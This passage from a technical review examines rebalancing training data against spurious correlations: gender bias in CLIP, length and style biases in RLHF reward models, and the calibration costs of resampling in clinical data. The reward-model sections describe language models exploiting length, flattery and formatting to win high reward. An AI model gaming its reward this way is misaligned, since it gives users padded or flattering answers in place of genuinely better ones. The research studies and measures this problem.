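Retrieval no longer got worse in their largest test, which used a newer training loss (SigLIP), ten billion examples, and a filter that removed poorly matched captions. To measure association bias, they showed the model one man and one woman and asked which was, for example, a nurse. The gender gap is the difference between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

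| Measure | Unbalanced | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gender gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy without task training | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO image-to-text retrieval | 86.0 | 87.1 |

Balancing had no downside here, but it removed only 12% to 28% of the gender gap. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing needs to be combined with other methods.

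### More data or balanced data?

Collecting more data does not seem to substitute for rebalancing. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples narrowed differences in accuracy between groups but did not reduce the preference for the label "Male" or the association between gender and occupation.

Ghate and Slaughter (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. According to *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models* (2026), they showed that the pretraining dataset is the dominant factor in a model's bias. Bias also tended to rise with performance on other tasks (correlations of 0.3 to 0.8). But the datasets differ in much more than balance, so the comparison can't show what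 balancing any one of them would do.

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on gender-balanced and unbalanced versions of a dataset with 100 billion examples. The largest of these controlled tests is the SigLIP comparison, which used ten billion examples and networks of only about 100 million parameters each.

### Length as a spurious attribute

Developers often train language models with the help of a *reward model*, which gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. The probability it assigns to the recorded preference is

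σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and training minimises −log of this probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

If the longer answer in a pair usually wins, length predicts the preference whether or not it caused it. Pairs in which the longer answer won are bias-aligned, and pairs in which the shorter one won are bias-conflicting. A longer answer may be more informative, so length isn't purely spurious, but a reward model that relies on it will also reward padding.

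*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured length bias in three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (votes on answers to technical questions) and RLCD (artificial preferences, from a model prompted to write better and worse answers). The longer answer won in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs, respectively. By REPAIR's measure, the bias from relative answer length is only 0.01 to 0.05, compared with 0.69 for the background in Waterbirds. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

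The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, both right and wrong, mostly followed length. So a weak clue can dominate when the real evidence is hard to learn. Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting language model to the original in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used.

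### Balancing preferences by length

To balance the data, Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in length, in steps of ten tokens (words or parts of words). For example, if the winner was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped some of the pairs with the longer winner until the numbers matched.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%), original | Accuracy (%), balanced | Length correlation, original | Length correlation, balanced |
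|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5 | 52.6 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0 | 61.9 | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0 | 73.1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets, but accuracy fell by seven to nine points on all three. Some loss is expected if the preferred answer in the evaluation pairs is still usually the longer one. But on WebGPT the balanced model did little better than guessing, so it had learned almost nothing it could use in place of length to predict which answer was preferred.

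On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models remain vulnerable to easy features even after balancing. Another possibility is that an attribute correlated with length, such as detail, remained unbalanced. The score would then rise with length even if the model did not use length itself.

Singhal and colleagues then trained seven-billion-parameter language models on these rewards. On Stack, answers averaged 148 tokens with balanced data, compared with 257 after standard training, and simulated judges preferred the answers from balanced data in 57% of comparisons. These judges may favour long answers, which makes a win for much shorter ones more convincing. On RLCD, balancing shortened answers from 94 to 82 tokens, but they won only 44% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues report no language-model result for balanced WebGPT data.

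Two other changes to the data left more of the correlation in place on WebGPT and Stack. The first, training only on pairs that an earlier reward model was unsure about, also lowered accuracy on all three datasets. The second, adding pairs in which an answer to the right prompt is preferred to an answer to a different prompt, lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy. But language models trained with these extra pairs still gave longer answers than the original model on all three datasets.

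Scores from newer reward models still correlate with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 for three eight-billion-parameter models, including two whose training was meant to prevent length bias.

### Writing the bias into rejected answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five possible biases: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features. People judged 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

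The training data were again only mildly skewed. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs instead of dropping existing ones. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original winner. They then fine-tuned a reward model on these pairs, in which the biased answer is the rejected one. The table gives disagreement with human judgements in percentage points.

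| Feature | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. With 100 human-judged pairs per feature, the last three changes are too small to support firm conclusions. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the models already preferred flattery less than humans did and preferred lists about as much.

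This risk follows from the method, since the response with the feature loses in every added pair. If 1,000 pairs differ in list formatting and the response with the list wins 655 of them, adding 310 pairs in which the list loses would make wins and losses equal. Adding more than that would train the model to penalize lists.

GPT-4o rewrites only the losing answers, so its artefacts could become a new shortcut, as with generated images. The improvements on vagueness and jargon probably don't come from this shortcut, since both answers in each test pair were rewrites. *RewardExplainer* (2026) builds its pairs the same way, but first uses a separate model to find the biases, so nobody has to list them in advance.

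### Reweighting pairs against style

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept the preference data fixed and changed the weights. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In its Easy split the correct answer has the richer style, in Normal the styles match, and in Hard the incorrect answer has the richer style. Easy therefore serves as a bias-aligned test set and Hard as a bias-conflicting one.

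Their method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of its parameters. For each training pair, measure how its loss varies with the loss on each RM-Bench split across these versions. The negative of this covariance, after subtracting the average training loss from the pair's loss, estimates how giving the pair more weight would change the benchmark loss.
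3. Solve for the weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard.
4. Train again with those weights.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent and averaged over five runs, of a reward model with nine billion parameters. The second set of weights used separate targets for subjects such as code and chat. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
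|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

When the wrong answer had the richer style, the original model chose it more than half the time. With three targets, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, but accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 and Normal did not improve. As in the experiments with several text sources, the weights mainly removed a fixed advantage for one kind of input without making the model better at judging content. Wang and colleagues aimed the weights at the same benchmark on which they report the gain, so the gain may be smaller on other tests of style.

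The weights transferred well to models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly to a model from another family, so a developer could compute them on a small model and use them on a larger one. Such gains are also possible without changing the data. *SteerRM* (2026) alters a reward model's internal features without retraining. Wang and colleagues quote an improvement of up to 13.2 points on Hard for this method, although on a different model.

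Wang and colleagues describe the largest effort to filter preference data, which selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. Its reward models achieved state-of-the-art results on RM-Bench for resisting length and formatting bias. The selection involved much more than balancing, so these results don't show how much balancing contributed.

### Bias in the trained language model

A reward model can look less biased on a fixed test set and still train a worse language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a three-billion-parameter model. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed too much confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem appeared when the model was trained without the penalty.

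They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a method removed a bias, replaced it with another or overcorrected it, because training moves the language model towards different answers. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out replacement or overcorrection. They recommend also measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers of language models optimised for the corrected reward.

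The experiment used a penalty rather than rebalanced data, so it shows a risk for rebalancing but doesn't measure it. Singhal and colleagues trained language models on length-balanced preferences, but they tracked length and overall preference, not confidence or flattery. No published experiment seems to compare training a frontier language model on balanced and unbalanced preference data, though developers may have done so privately.

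## What does rebalancing cost, and how should one choose a method?

Rebalancing usually lowers accuracy on the common groups, because the model stops relying on a clue that was correct for most of the training data. The size of the loss depends heavily on the method. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods on real datasets. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

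| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 95.8 / 45.6 | 80.5 / 73.1 | 92.0 / 91.5 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 / 50.9 | 91.3 / 59.5 | 83.9 / 80.2 |
| MultiNLI | 80.1 / 76.4 | 80.5 / 73.0 | 82.1 / 78.7 |

On CelebA, Just Train Twice lost 15 points of average accuracy and gained 28 points on the worst group. Group DRO, which had the attribute labels, lost 4 and gained 46. Improving worst-group accuracy therefore does not always require a large drop in average accuracy.

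Precision, the share of predictions of a given class that are correct, can also fall. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. The CelebA counts show how this can happen. Suppose one model correctly classifies 99% of the people who aren't blond and 80% of those who are. Then 93% of the people it calls blond are blond. A second model that correctly classifies 90% of each group has better worst-group accuracy, but only 61% of the people it calls blond are, because most people in CelebA aren't blond and it calls 10% of them blond.

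### Lost variety and repeated examples

Subsampling does little harm when plenty of data remain. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) balanced the classes in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. In one dataset, about 3% of 5,636 people died of cardiovascular disease. Subsampling lowered the AUROC of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.65, while duplicating the records of people who died left it at 0.73. In another dataset, with 3.7 million blood-glucose readings, subsampling raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91.

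Repeating examples has a different cost. The *calibration slope* shows whether predicted probabilities are too extreme. It should be 1, and a lower value is a sign of overfitting. These are some of the slopes that Andersen and colleagues report:

| Model and task | Original data | Rare class repeated | Common class subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon (combines many models), undiagnosed diabetes | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
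| TabPFN (pretrained network for tables), raised ketones | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Gradient boosting, death in intensive care | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Logistic regression, coronary disease | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

In the first three rows, repetition lowered the slope far more than subsampling did, although both produced the same class balance. This is probably because flexible models memorise the copies, which a logistic regression with few inputs can't do. However, the slope of a neural network for self-reported diabetes stayed at about 0.9.

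Repeating examples before splitting the data can also inflate test scores, because copies of one example can land in both the training and the test set. SMOTE carries the same risk, because it may generate a synthetic training example from one that ends up in the test set. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 37% of SMOTE's applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it. It cites an investigation of more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the investigators split the data first.

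### Labels and computation

The rarest group determines how many labels a project needs. One CelebA image in 117 shows a blond man, so finding a hundred blond men by labelling images at random would take 11,700 gender labels. But hair colour is already labelled, and about one in 17 blond people is a man, so labelling gender only among blond people takes about 1,750. Even with a hundred blond men, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points.

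Labelling the biased attribute in the validation set may not always be necessary. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training on six datasets. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked, which requires only class labels, gave worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy, the kind of rule that performed so badly in the benchmark by Idrissi and colleagues, gave a gap of 15.0 points. However, the worst-class rule can miss a bias that affects both classes equally. If 95% of each class appears on the matching background, a model that uses only the background scores 95% on both classes.

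Tuning multiplies the computation needed by methods that train a second network, such as Just Train Twice. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for every algorithm on every dataset, so a method that trains two networks could need 32 runs per dataset. Last-layer retraining adds only a small classifier to each run. Judging by Idrissi and colleagues' best settings, subsampling saves time mainly on large datasets.

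### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. Of the images to which it gives an 80% probability of "blond", 80% should show blond people. Class balancing disturbs this in a predictable way. By Bayes' rule, the odds that image x belongs to class 1 rather than class 0 are

p(1 | x) / p(0 | x) = [p(x | 1) / p(x | 0)] · [p(1) / p(0)]

Balancing the classes changes only the last factor, the class odds. To undo the change:

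corrected odds = predicted odds · (true class odds / training class odds)

In CelebA, 14.9% of the images show blond people, so the true odds of "blond" are 0.149/0.851, or 0.175. Class balancing raises the training odds to 1, so the classifier's output odds have to be multiplied by 0.175 to correct for it. An output of 0.50 then becomes a probability of about 0.15, and an output of 0.90 becomes 0.61. "Blond" is more likely than not only when the output is above about 0.85.

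The formula assumes that each class contains the same mix of images as it did before balancing. Group balancing violates this assumption because it raises the share of men among the blond people in CelebA from 6% to 50%. If the network can recognise gender, the right correction depends on gender. An output of 0.50 should become 0.24 for a woman and 0.02 for a man, since those are the shares of women and men in the dataset who are blond. The formula would give 0.15 for both.

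But correcting by gender puts back the association that balancing removed. If gender and hair colour are independent where the model will be used, the single correction is right again. If they are still correlated there, calibrated probabilities have to reflect that.

### Measured miscalibration

The available measurements concern class balancing, mostly on tables of clinical data. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports on models that predict whether ovarian tumours are malignant, trained on data from 2,695 women, 518 of whom had malignant tumours. The *calibration intercept*, the amount to add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average, was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 after subsampling, repetition or SMOTE. The odds formula predicts log(518/2,177), or −1.44,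 so it accounts for nearly all of the error.

In this study, balancing the classes achieved nothing that changing the threshold couldn't. On the original data, with a threshold of 0.5, a logistic regression found 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Either balancing the classes or lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of tumours that were malignant, raised the percentage of malignant tumours found to around 70% and lowered the percentage of benign ones cleared to around 75%. If doctors had used the balanced models' uncorrected probabilities to treat everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, they would have done more harm than by treating no one, according to the study's measure of unnecessary against necessary treatment.

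Andersen and colleagues found the same problem across ten datasets. Balancing raised the median Brier score (the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method, and didn't systematically improve the AUROC. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 studies of SMOTE and related methods and found that none had measured calibration.

The odds correction can fail to improve calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting on five tabular datasets and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. After SMOTE, the odds correction raised gradient boosting's error from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, which uses held-out data to fit a rising curve from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies, lowered it to 0.026.

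Liu attributes this to interpolation changing what the rare class looks like. Alternatively, the trees may have barely learned the new class odds. Across both kinds of model, SMOTE raised the error only from 0.052 to 0.061, compared with 0.186 for subsampling, so the formula had little to correct. If so, the formula could also overcorrect in a large network where the effect of weighting has faded during training. It should be safest after class subsampling.

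Liu also reports that subsampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 34 positive examples, and blames the training set's size of about 50 examples. As a control, Liu trained a model on a balanced random subset of the same size, and it did equally badly. But drawing a balanced subset is itself subsampling, so the control can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the changed odds. For comparison, a model that had learned nothing from balanced data would predict 50% for everyone and have an error of 0.49.

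Moving the threshold is therefore a good alternative to resampling for class imbalance alone, but it can't replace group balancing. A model that classifies birds by their background gives a landbird on water a higher waterbird score than a waterbird on land, and moving the threshold doesn't change that order.

### Biases outside the benchmarks

Kuang and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are unlike real data. They measure the *magnitude* of the bias for each value a of the spurious attribute:

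magnitude(a) = Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / p(y | a)], summed over the labels y

An attribute value's magnitude is zero if the value gives no information about the label. The *prevalence* is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the reported prevalence is 1 for the synthetic benchmarks, 0.08 for the link between skateboards and men in COCO, and 0.15 for the link between race and risk score in COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset. The COCO figure is low because few pictures contain a skateboard. A skateboard makes it more likely that the person is male, but its absence gives little information either way.

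Applied to the group counts given earlier, the same formula shows that the standard datasets are far from uniform:

| Dataset | Magnitude for each attribute value | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land 0.43, water 0.96 | 1 |
| CelebA | Women 0.03, men 0.18 | 0.42 |
| MultiNLI | Negation 0.41, no negation 0.00 | 0.07 |
| CivilComments | Identity 0.01, no identity 0.01 | 0 |

MultiNLI is much closer to COCO than to Waterbirds, and it is also where equal-groups balancing did worst against group DRO.

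Methods that rely on a biased model work less well when prevalence is low. Most examples are then *bias-neutral*, with no misleading or helpful shortcut. The biased model has to learn the real features to classify them, so its loss on them is low and they get little weight when the main network is trained. Kuang and colleagues measured the effect on Colored MNIST. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on balanced test data.

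| Bias in the training data | ERM | Learning from Failure | With shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 70.2 | 93.2 |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.7 | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| High magnitude, low prevalence | 89.8 | 63.3 | 89.1 |
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 53.4 | 64.6 | 68.0 |

Learning from Failure helped only in the last row, which resembles the benchmark on which it became known. Vandenhirtz and colleagues had seen a similar reversal when bias-conflicting images were common.

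The last column shows a remedy proposed by Kuang and colleagues, who cut each image into patches and shuffle them before training the biased model. This destroys the digit's shape but keeps its colour. When bias is rare, the remedy brings average accuracy back to about the level of ERM, though on Corrupted CIFAR-10 the method remained below ERM in the first three settings. The remedy also requires knowing which features define the label and how to destroy them.

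The claim that real biases have low prevalence rests mainly on COCO and COMPAS, with one attribute measured in each. A dataset could contain many rare biases that together affect most of its examples. Still, the first row of the table is a good reason to check that data are biased before debiasing them.

### Different kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. They distinguish four ways in which training data can differ from test data. They also trained the features and the last layer separately, with and without balancing, and report the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM:

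| Problem in the training data | Balanced last layer | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute predicts the label | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Some attribute values are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Some attribute values are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with the other two problems. This supports last-layer retraining where it applies, and confirms that changing frequencies is the wrong approach when an attribute value is missing from the data.

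With no attribute labels, class-balanced resampling raised mean worst-group accuracy over all 12 datasets from 59.9% to 64.3%, but more than nine tenths of that gain came from two datasets, CheXpert and CelebA. DFR had the highest mean, 66.2%, but without Waterbirds its mean is 64.2%, compared with 63.8% for resampling. DFR's Waterbirds score is probably high largely because the validation images are evenly split. Learning from Failure averaged 52.9%, seven points below ERM, which fits Kuang and colleagues' warning.

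### Choosing data for speed

Teams also drop data for reasons unrelated to bias. A *coreset* is a small subset chosen to train a model almost as well as the full dataset. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five ways of scoring examples on ten benchmarks. One score, EL2N, measures the distance between a trained model's predicted probabilities and the correct label, so hard examples score high. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after training on 40% of the data. The group-balanced subsets are as balanced as the group sizes allow.

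| Dataset | Random | Group-balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| UrbanCars, several shortcuts | 16.8 | 50.4 | 23.2 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 71.1 | 38.3 | 79.0 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 43.2 |

Group balancing beat random selection on seven of the ten benchmarks. Keeping the easiest examples usually removed the bias-conflicting ones, as on Waterbirds, though it had the opposite effect on CelebA. Very small subsets of easy examples often gave high average accuracy, which hid the harm from losing bias-conflicting examples.

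A less biased subset didn't always produce a less biased model. Dharmasiri and colleagues built small subsets with the same number of examples from each group, choosing either the hardest examples or random ones. Worst-group accuracy with the hardest examples was the same as with random ones, or worse. The hardest examples may include mislabelled or very unusual images, and leaving out the hardest 3% helped in some of the smallest subsets. This qualifies the result from *Just Train Twice*, where it hardly mattered which members of each group the method repeated.

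One score in the study by Dharmasiri and colleagues used an example's distance from the nearest cluster centre in latent space. On UrbanCars, MetaShift (cats and dogs in different settings) and CivilComments, this score found bias-conflicting examples about as well as chance. Anyone resampling by latent rarity therefore has reason to check what the rare examples are. The researchers kept the number of training steps fixed, so the study doesn't measure savings in computation.

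### A table for choosing

More than one row can apply. In the last column, "evidence" means experiments support the advice, and "inference" means it follows from the arguments above but lacks a direct test here. The group sizes are rough guides.

| Situation | Try first | Main risk | Test to run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute labelled, hundreds of examples in the rarest group | Subsample to equal groups | Discards useful variety | Compare every group's accuracy with weighted sampling | Evidence for the method, inference for the size limit |
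| Attribute labelled, only tens in the rarest group | Start from a pretrained network, train by ERM, then balance the last layer | Overfits the few rare examples | Repeat with several random draws and test on new rare examples | Evidence from Waterbirds, inference elsewhere |
| Attribute labelled, but its telling value is uncommon, as in MultiNLI | Group DRO with strong regularisation | Fails if the network fits every example | Compare with weights for independence | Evidence from MultiNLI, inference for the comparison |
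| Attribute labelled only in a small held-out set | Retrain the last layer on part of that set | Leaves too few examples for testing | Keep a separate labelled test set | Evidence for retraining |
| No attribute labels | Balance the classes and retrain the last layer | Leaves the bias in place, or strengthens it | Label the attribute in a sample of errors before trying error-based weights | Evidence for mixed results, inference for the test |
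| A combination is missing | Collect real examples of it | Generated substitutes may contain artefacts | Test on real examples of the combination | Evidence that rebalancing fails, inference for the remedy |
| Only the classes are unbalanced, and probabilities matter | Keep the original data and move the threshold | Class frequencies may change in use | Plot predicted against observed frequencies | Evidence from tabular data, inference for images and text |
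| Groups need balancing, and probabilities matter | Balance the groups, then recalibrate on data like those in use | Good overall calibration can hide errors within groups | Plot calibration separately for each group | Inference |
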